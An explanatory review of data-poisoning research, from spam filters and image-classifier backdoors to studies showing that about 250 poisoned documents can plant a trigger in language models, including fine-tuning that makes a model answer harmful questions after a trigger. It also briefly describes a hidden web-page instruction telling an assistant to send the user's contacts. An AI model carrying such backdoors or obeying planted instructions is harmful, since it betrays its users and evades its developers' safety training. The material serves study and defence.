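# Data poisoning of neural networks and the role of unbounded activation functions

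## What data poisoning is and what an activation function does

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't have to break into the finished model, because its owner unknowingly trains the fault into it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists web scraping, open datasets and outside data vendors as ways for poisoned data to enter a training set, and notes that such collections are too large for anyone to check every item in practice.

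The problem first appeared in spam filters, which then worked by counting how often each word occurred in spam and in ordinary mail. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University in Canada, mixed common English words into the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. Its precision (the share of messages flagged as spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Later writers differ on the field's origin. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures of computer worms. Zhao and colleagues credit the idea to Barreno and colleagues.

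### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Data such as the pixel values of a photograph go in, and scores for the possible answers come out. Training means finding weights that give good answers, and it runs as a loop. The training program takes some examples, each with its correct answer (the label), and computes the network's output for them. A loss function turns the gap between output and label into one number, which is large when the output is badly wrong. The program then works out the gradient, which records for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

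new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The loop then repeats with the next examples, often for many thousands of rounds. The loss on a set of examples is the average of their individual losses, so the gradient is also an average. All the examples contribute to changes in the same weights, and the calculation doesn't depend on who supplied an example or why.

A toy model shows the consequences. Its output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the label. For one example, the gradient is therefore (f − y)·x₁ for w₁ and (f − y)·x₂ for w₂. The input x₁ carries the real information about the class, while x₂ is 1 if a small sticker is present and 0 if it is absent. The training set holds 99 clean examples without a sticker, some with x₁ = 1 and the label +1, and the rest with x₁ = −1 and the label −1. An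 attacker adds one example with x₁ = 1, a sticker, and the wrong label −1.

Both weights start at zero. Each clean example contributes −1 to the gradient for w₁ and nothing to the gradient for w₂, while the poisoned example contributes +1 to both. The averages are −0.98 and +0.01, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves w₁ to 0.098 and w₂ to −0.001. The clean examples outweigh the poisoned one in the gradient for w₁, but only the poisoned example affects w₂, because x₂ is zero in all the clean ones. The weight w₁ gets close to its final value of 1 within a few dozen steps. The weight w₂ falls slowly towards −2, and after about 700 steps the sticker is enough to flip the answer. Once both weights have converged, the model gets all 99 clean examples exactly right and answers −1 whenever the sticker is present.

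I have, so to speak, nothing up the sleeve here except the zeros.

Those zeros make the toy model easier to poison than a real network, where a trigger usually shares some features with clean examples, so training on the clean examples works against the poisoning. Finding out how many poisoned examples a real network takes requires experiments and proofs.

### What the attacker wants

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, the goal is to make the model worse in general, ideally useless. Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter in 2008 by writing spam full of words from legitimate mail. After training on it, the filter began to block legitimate messages. The owner can usually notice such an attack because accuracy on ordinary inputs falls. An attacker who only assigns wrong labels may need to mislabel a large percentage of the training set.

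A targeted attack changes the network's answer on a few chosen inputs, such as photographs of one person, without affecting its other answers. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by inserting several mislabeled examples. Researchers have therefore mostly studied the harder clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example has a label that looks correct. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, altered training images so that they still looked normal, but the network's internal representation of them was close to that of the target image.

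A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present in the input. Gu and colleagues introduced the standard method, BadNets, in 2017. They put a small patch on some training images and relabeled those images as one class, the target class. The trained classifier then assigned images with the patch to the target class and classified other images normally. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use, and according to NIST no other attack in the literature needs both.

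### What the attacker can reach and know

Attackers also differ in whether they can change labels, inputs, or both. Zhao and colleagues observe that most backdoor attacks change both. In practice, attackers control labels less often than the BadNets recipe suggests. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus programs assign the label. A clean-label attack fits that situation better, though it typically needs more poisoned examples.

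Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about these, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers study this case because a defence that works against a white-box attacker should also work against weaker ones. At the other extreme, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves results about an attacker who knows none of the individual training examples.

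*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes attackers who plant backdoors in image classifiers by their access. The "basic" attacker can add training examples but cannot see the other data or the training process. The "advanced" attacker can gather enough data to train a stand-in for the victim's model, or even controls the training, as an insider or an outside contractor might. The "adaptive" attacker controls the training and also knows the defence. An attack that succeeds when the attacker controls the training is little evidence of what a stranger could do by posting pictures on the web.

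### Attacks and errors that resemble poisoning

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to fool a model already in use, without changing the model's weights. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, mostly made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. A backdoor trigger is also used on a model already in use, but it works because of what happened in training, whereas an adversarial input can fool a network trained only on clean data.

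Prompt injection applies to language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they read as text. For example, a web page might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the user's contacts to some address. An AI assistant that reads the page may follow it. Here too the weights do not change, and an assistant that never opens the page is unaffected.

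Label noise is accidental mislabeling. An annotator might tag a photograph of a husky as a wolf by mistake, producing the same item that a label-flipping attack could. Training does not automatically protect against either. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues describe, deep networks fitted completely random labels with no training errors. Random mistakes share no pattern, so they don't teach the network a rule that someone could later exploit, but systematic mistakes might. If every picture from one camera carried a date stamp and the same wrong label, the stamp could work as a trigger even though nobody planted it. Wang and colleagues mention a related case, the "intrinsic" backdoor, which arises when a natural feature is nearly identical across a class. They consider distinguishing it from a planted backdoor an open problem.

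In direct tampering, an attacker changes the model's weights without touching the training data. The attacker might intercept a trained model on its way to the customer and edit the weights. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send in their weight changes, a participant can send in manipulated ones. The result may be the same backdoor, but a check of the training data would not find it.

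### Logits, margins and attack success

Wang and colleagues built a classifier that is small enough to draw and useful for defining the quantities researchers measure. Each input is a pair of numbers in one of three classes, with 500 training examples per class. The attacker's target is class 3.

For each input, the classifier computes a logit for every class, a raw score with no fixed scale. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose an input from class 1 gets the logits 5, 2 and 1. The classifier chooses class 1 and gives it a probability of about 94%. The classification margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so class 1 has a margin of 5 − 2 = 3, class 2 has 2 − 5 = −3, and class 3 has 1 − 5 = −4. Only the chosen class has a positive margin, unless two classes tie for the largest logit.

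When the attacker adds the trigger to the same input, the logits become 4, 1 and 9. The network predicts class 3 with a margin of 9 − 4 = 5 and a probability of about 99%. But a large margin does not prove an attack. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that a class with strong features of its own can have an unusually large margin even in an unpoisoned network.

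The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. Testers normally take these inputs from classes other than the target, because inputs from the target class should receive that output anyway. In the three-class experiment, the success rate was 92% with 10 poisoned examples (about 0.7% of the training set) and 99% with 100 (about 6%). Accuracy on clean inputs was nearly 91% in both cases.

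A triggered input that misses the target class may still land in another wrong class, so Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, also report how many triggered inputs are classified correctly. Even an unpoisoned model has an attack success rate above zero. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate this rate for a simple two-class model. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the rate equals the model's ordinary error rate. If the trigger resembles the target class, a strong enough one can push the rate towards 100%. Seddik and Seddik rightly do not call this a backdoor.

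### Activation functions, bounded and unbounded

The network has several layers of neurons, and the last layer outputs the logits. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The output, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. The activation function has to be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer.

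The table lists six common activation functions with their outputs for sums of 1, 10 and 100. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The slope of 0.01 in LeakyReLU is a common choice, but designers can pick another.

| Function | Formula | z = 1 | z = 10 | z = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| LeakyReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise 0.01z | 1 | 10 | 100 |
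| GELU | z · Φ(z) | 0.84 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.73 | 0.99995 | 1.00 |
| Tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReLU6 | min(max(0, z), 6) | 1 | 6 | 6 |

When the sum grows from 10 to 100, the output of ReLU, LeakyReLU and GELU also grows tenfold. These functions are unbounded, whereas sigmoid and tanh level off just below 1 and ReLU6 stops at 6. For a sum of −100, ReLU gives 0 and GELU practically 0, while LeakyReLU gives −1 and keeps falling as the sum falls. Because ReLU is unbounded only upwards, a defender who wants to limit it after training needs only a ceiling for each neuron, which is called activation clipping. ReLU6 is in effect a ReLU with such a ceiling built in from the start.

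Even with an unbounded activation function such as ReLU, each neuron in a trained network has a largest possible output, because pixel values lie in a fixed range and the weights are finite. Training can raise a ReLU neuron's maximum by enlarging the weights, but a sigmoid neuron's output cannot exceed 1.

ReLU replaced sigmoid in deep networks because it keeps gradients larger. To find the gradient for a weight in an early layer, the training program multiplies together the weights and the slopes of the activation functions in the layers above it. The slope of sigmoid is never more than 0.25, and at a sum of 10 it is about 0.00005. Ten layers of sigmoids therefore shrink the gradient by a factor of at least about a million, unless large weights compensate, and the early layers hardly learn. ReLU avoids this shrinkage for positive sums, where its slope is exactly 1. *Post-Training Overfitting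 Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) also attributes ReLU's popularity to its large gradients, which speed up learning.

They also connect ReLU with poisoning, building on *MM-BD*, earlier work by Wang, Miller and Kesidis with Zhen Xiang. They claim that backdoor poisoning makes a classifier overfit to the trigger, with unusually large margins for the target class. They say unbounded ReLU activations particularly aid this overfitting because these activations let large signals through the network, and those signals override the features that would otherwise put an input in its true class.

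## Poisoning experiments on image classifiers

The claim about ReLU concerns networks that an attacker has already poisoned. Researchers developed ways to poison image classifiers in a series of experiments between 2017 and 2024, and later experiments changed the conclusions of earlier ones. The researchers did not set out to compare activation functions, so their results show how well poisoning works in general, but not whether ReLU makes it easier.

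Most of the experiments use one of two small datasets. MNIST has 60,000 grayscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 color training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes including birds, dogs, frogs and airplanes.

### A patch backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with a small ReLU network that classified 99.5% of clean MNIST digits correctly. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was dark in all the clean images, so the trigger pixel was zero in those images, like the sticker input in the toy model. They then copied a random share of the training images, lit the pixel in each copy, changed its label, and added the copies to the training set.

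BadNets tested all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. At most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one, such as a 3 as a 4. The network got this wrong on 0.56% of triggered images, and its clean error (0.48%) was slightly lower than that of the unpoisoned network (0.50%). The attack still worked when triggered copies made up 10% of the training set, which is thousands of images and far more than later attacks needed.

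The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a larger network that finds signs in a picture and sorts them into three classes. The trigger was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The network misclassified 90% to 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% without poisoning. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that an owner who checked accuracy by class might well notice. Gu and his coauthors also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

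Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor survives transfer learning, in which a developer reuses a trained network for a new task and retrains only its last layers. After retraining on clean Swedish signs, the backdoored network classified 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network trained without the backdoor. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches a stronger variant, in which they found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. This step tampers with the network directly, so it is not data poisoning.

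The attacker in *BadNets* trains the network as well as poisoning the data. In some of the MNIST attacks, the researchers had to change the learning rate or the batch size to get training to converge. The experiments therefore show that an ordinary network can learn a backdoor alongside its normal task, but not that an outsider could plant one just by contributing images.

### One poisoned image under transfer learning

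Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, studied a targeted clean-label attack by an outsider who knows the network's weights. For example, the attacker might want the network to classify a photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog, but cannot alter the photograph.

The attack works on features, which are the outputs of the last layer before the logits. Write f(x) for the list of features that the network computes for an image x. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, the base image b, and searches for an image p that minimizes

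‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

The first term is small when the network's features for p are close to those of the fish, and the second is small when the pixels of p are close to those of the dog. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. The search alternates between changing the pixels to bring the features closer to those of the fish and moving the pixels back towards those of the dog. The result still looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog". Shafahi and colleagues call the method feature collision.

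"Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks" reports an attack on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Every layer except the last was frozen, and the last was retrained on 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image intended to make the network misclassify a chosen test image. The experiment was repeated for 1,099 different target images, and the attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

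A short calculation explains why one image can be enough. With the other layers frozen, f is fixed, and the last layer computes a score w·f(x) plus a constant. The scores of the poisoned image and the target differ by w·(f(p) − f(t)), which can be no larger than ‖w‖·‖f(p) − f(t)‖. If the features nearly coincide, the last layer cannot separate the two images unless its weights become very large. Training pushes the poisoned image onto the dog side because of its label, and the target goes with it. (Linear models like this last layer are also the simplest case in which theorists have proved that one poisoned example can be enough.)

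The experiment also favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples. It could therefore fit every label, including the poisoned image's. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

### Why the attack is harder when all layers train

In the second experiment, they trained every layer of a small ReLU network on CIFAR-10, and the attack with a single poisoned image failed. The early layers adjusted until the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again, while the target airplane kept the features of an airplane. The attack had exploited flaws in f, and training on the correctly labeled poisoned image repaired them. The calculation above no longer helps the attacker, because training can move f(p) and f(t) apart.

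Shafahi and colleagues made the target harder to separate from the poisoned images. They used 50 different base images and blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each one before the search. To separate them, the network would have had to find features that distinguish the target from all 50 at once. With 50 poisoned images, about 0.1% of the training set, the network classified a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with the airplanes the network was initially least confident about.

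The mechanism also changed. In the transfer experiment, the boundary between the classes rotated by an average of 23 degrees to include the target. When all layers were trained, the boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree, and the target's features moved across it.

In what Shafahi and colleagues call "end-to-end training", the network started from weights already trained on clean CIFAR-10, rather than from random weights, and then trained for ten more epochs (passes through the training set) with a very small learning rate. The victim's features therefore started out exactly as the attacker had expected. A network trained from random weights learns features that the attacker has never seen, and in 2018 it was still an open question whether clean-label poisoning could work against such a network.

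### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Feature collision is a heuristic, since what the attacker really cares about is the network after training. Written out, the attacker chooses small pixel changes Δ to solve

minimize over Δ: L_adv(θ*(Δ)), where θ*(Δ) = the weights that minimize L_train(θ, Δ)

Here L_train is the victim's loss on the partly poisoned training set, and L_adv is the loss on the target image with the attacker's label. The problem has two levels because every change to Δ changes the training problem, and the attacker must then evaluate the new solution. To improve a single pixel, the attacker needs to know how changing it would affect the final weights. Computing this exactly requires tracing the effect back through all of training, perhaps 100,000 steps. An earlier group tried a version of this and concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other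 models.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, replaced the full training run with two steps:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀, Δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁, Δ)

They then adjusted the pixel changes Δ to lower L_adv(θ₂), so that two training steps would move the weights in the direction the attacker wanted. Pixel changes designed for one network at one point in training did not carry over to others, so Huang and colleagues averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarted them from new random weights.

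The attack poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set used to train the victim networks from scratch. Apart from a slight shift in color, no pixel value changed by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. With birds as targets and dogs as poisoned images, it succeeded in 72% of cases on a ResNet20 (a common 20-layer design), while feature collision never succeeded in the same test. Clean accuracy hardly changed until the poisoning rate reached 10%. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the same poisoned dog images also succeeded in more than 15% of attempts against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training settings.

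*MetaPoison* overturned the view that clean-label attacks need a pretrained network, but Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that poisoning ImageNet with its method would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own method took less than four hours.

It starts from an attack that the clean-label rule forbids, which is to put the target into the training set with the wrong label. That image would contribute the gradient ∇L_adv to training. Geiping and colleagues instead change correctly labeled images until their combined gradient g points in nearly the same direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. For a small learning rate α, one training step along g changes the attacker's loss as follows:

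L_adv(θ − αg) ≈ L_adv(θ) − α g·∇L_adv(θ)

If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the last product is positive and the attacker's loss falls, even though the victim is only trying to lower the training loss. The attacker matches the gradients on one trained network, but the victim's weights pass through thousands of other values during training. A proof in *Witches' Brew* assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout. The evidence for this is a measurement on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. The average alignment with the attacker's gradient stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned run, but turned negative after the first phase in a clean run.

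On CIFAR-10, with 1% of images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, *MetaPoison* in 42.5% and feature collision in 1.25%. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the images, more than 500, by at most 8 per pixel value. Models trained from scratch on the poisoned data misclassified the target 80% of the time. This was the first such result on a full-sized dataset, whereas most of the evidence comes from tiny images. The attack was less effective against Cloud AutoML. In five runs with much larger pixel changes, the attacker's label ranked first only once, although it was always in the top five.

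### The same attacks under equal settings

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, asked how much of this success came from the way each group set up its tests. They first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, then ran these and two newer attacks under common rules, with random targets, 100 trials per test and pixel changes of at most 8. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent. The attacker could poison 25 of 2,500 images in the transfer tests and 500 of 50,000 in training from scratch.

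| Attack | Original setting | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26.0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 |

The two polytope attacks surround the target's features with those of several poisoned images, and the two backdoor attacks use a small patch as the trigger.

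Several ordinary choices by the victim account for the fall. The original tests of feature collision used neither random cropping and flipping of the training images nor plain gradient descent, both of which are standard. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used both, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%. When they merely mirrored the target image, it fell to 7%, which suggests the attack would be unreliable against camera images of a real object such as a car. Some of the original "clean-label" images were also so distorted that a person could not have recognized them, and the limit on pixel changes ruled these out.

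The columns for known and unknown networks show how much an attack depends on knowing the victim's network. Bullseye polytope's success rate drops from 85% to 8.5% when the victim uses a different network from the one the attacker prepared for. An attacker can reduce this drop by preparing the poisoned images on several networks. On the same benchmark, Geiping and colleagues report 29.67% for gradient matching prepared on a single ResNet-18, a little above the 26.0% in the table. That figure is an average of results that include 45% against other ResNet-18 networks and only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Preparing the images on six networks of three designs raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

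Even the ranking of attacks depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, another set of small photographs, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against networks trained from scratch, and gradient matching in 32%. The results also can't be scaled by poisoning rate. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent pattern. I therefore treat the percentages in this literature as results for particular set-ups, and trust the large differences more than the exact values.

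### Attacks on overall accuracy

The attacks described so far leave most predictions unchanged. Ruining a network's overall accuracy turned out to be much harder. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, started from the same two-level problem but maximized the loss on a set of held-out images. They used the curvature of the training loss to estimate how the poisoned images would change the trained weights, and they trained a second network to produce all the poisoned images at once. The poisoned images kept their correct labels. Poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set had the following effect on test accuracy, in percent.

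| Dataset and network | Clean | After mislabeling 3% | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 90.83 | 89.56 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 97.99 | 96.54 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 99.12 | 98.02 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 68.99 | 65.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 94.79 | 89.41 |

Simple mislabeling barely hurts the neural networks. The new attack more than doubles ResNet-18's error rate, but the network still classifies about nine in ten images correctly, and the attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. *MetaPoison*, adapted to the same goal, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also found that an older attack, which had looked effective on 1,000 MNIST images, lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.37 points on the full dataset. They knew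 of no earlier attack of this kind on data more complex than MNIST or CIFAR-10.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, achieved a complete collapse, though with a far stronger attacker. In federated learning, a malicious participant can wreck the model by sending harmful gradients, and they asked whether images could do the same damage. At each training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient and then searches for images whose gradient is as close to it as possible. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust and the network has many more weights.

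Three of four runs diverged when a small convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 using plain gradient descent, with 1% of the images in each batch poisoned. Divergence can reduce accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. Poisoning did much less damage under Adam, a variant that rescales the gradient before each step. The same poisoning rate lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%, though the network needed six epochs instead of four to reach it. At a rate of 20%, the best accuracy was still 62.1%, after 22 epochs. Sending the harmful gradients directly was more effective than using poisoned images, and reduced accuracy to about 10% under both methods. The image attack was also weaker when the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones.

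Their attacker sees the current weights at every step and makes new images each time. Poisoning 1% of every batch for 50 epochs would use about half as many different images as the training set contains. In *Witches' Brew*, 1% means 500 images, which the attacker fixes before training begins without seeing the victim's weights.

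## Poisoning experiments on language models

If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training set, larger models would be safer because they train on more data. A language model with 13 billion weights might learn from 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments into which a program splits text), so poisoning 1% of them would take 2.6 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one simple backdoor at every model size they tried.

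Companies train language models in stages. In pre-training, the network reads a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each next token. The correct answer is whatever token comes next in the document, so nobody has to label the data, and anyone whose web page is in the collection controls both the input and the label. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on sample requests with good answers. After that, many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Outsiders can add text to the web more easily than to post-training data, which companies often select and check.

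### Earlier experiments

Pre-training is expensive, so researchers began by poisoning fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues recount that in 2023, Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to make the model T5 treat a chosen phrase as negative. Most papers on poisoning fine-tuning data reported a poisoning rate, but none of those that Souly and colleagues review tested how an attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

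*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to poison pre-training and then follow the effect through post-training. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from the attacker. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. Three of the four attacks used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model a false belief or a preference for one product over another.

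After supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had its intended effect. Some poisoned models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, but wrote as fluently as unpoisoned models when it did not. The gibberish attack persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

It is unclear from these percentages how much poisoned data an attack on a larger training set would require. Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model size, so a rate of 0.1% was always 100 million tokens, and the number of poisoned documents always changed together with their share of the data.

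### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their proportion by holding the number fixed while the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of data, making eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained with three random seeds per document count, for 72 models in all.

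Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. A model that learned the pattern would produce normal text until the trigger appeared, and then gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior partly because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas most backdoors show up only after fine-tuning.

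To measure the attack's success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of clean text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the probability of a typical token, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a probability of about 1%. Random text has a high perplexity. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

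The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. The table gives the results for 250 documents. Its perplexity increases are approximate figures for late in training, taken from Anthropic's account of the study. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% | Perplexity increase |
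|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 | 400–500 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor, even though the largest model saw almost 22 times as much text. If the poisoned share of the training data had decided the outcome, an attacker would have needed more than 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest. With 500 documents, the difference between sizes nearly disappeared, and all four models ended with an increase between 355 and 460.

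The timing also suggests that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents a model has seen. With 500 in the data, perplexity began to rise after 20% to 25% of training, when a model had seen between 100 and 125 of them. With 250, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after 55% to 60% of training, or roughly 140 to 150 documents, and the smallest model after about 75%, or nearly 190. A run with 100 poisoned documents ended before the model had seen enough of them for the attack to work.

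### Why a fixed number can be enough

A rare trigger has much the same advantage as the sticker in the toy model. Ordinary web text almost never contains the trigger, so hardly any clean documents train the model to produce normal text after it.

A short calculation shows what this means for dilution. Suppose the training program goes through n examples once, in batches of B. Because each step uses the batch's average gradient, a poisoned example with gradient g moves a weight by about ηg/B in the one step in which it appears, where η is the learning rate. If clean examples do not affect that weight, k poisoned examples together move it by about

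k × ηg/B

The size of the training set, n, does not appear in the result. More clean data means more training steps, but each poisoned example still contributes as much as before. In the toy model, every step used all 100 examples, so more clean data would have slowed the poisoning. In a real network, clean and poisoned examples use most of the same weights, and g changes as the network learns. The calculation therefore explains why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their proportion of the data, but it cannot predict the specific number, 250.

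Another possible explanation is that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples offsets the dilution of the poison in their larger training sets. Comparing the four main models can't separate the two explanations, because model size and data grew together. But the 600-million-parameter model was also trained with half and double the usual data, and the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three cases, despite the fourfold range in clean text. That favors the first explanation, at least over this range.

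Souly and colleagues also tested a different behavior on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight model from its halfway point, using data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, regardless of the rate.

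Models needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. In another test, they trained on batches of only poisoned examples, starting from three points in Pythia's training. The attack reached a high success rate after four batches in each case, even though the last starting point came after four times as much clean data as the first. Those four batches held 4,096 examples, far more than 250.

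### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful questions when a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they included one in which the model refused a harmful question without the trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

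Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under this formula, a hundredfold increase in data raises that number by only three or four. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the fit shows that the dependence was weak in their data but does not establish a law.

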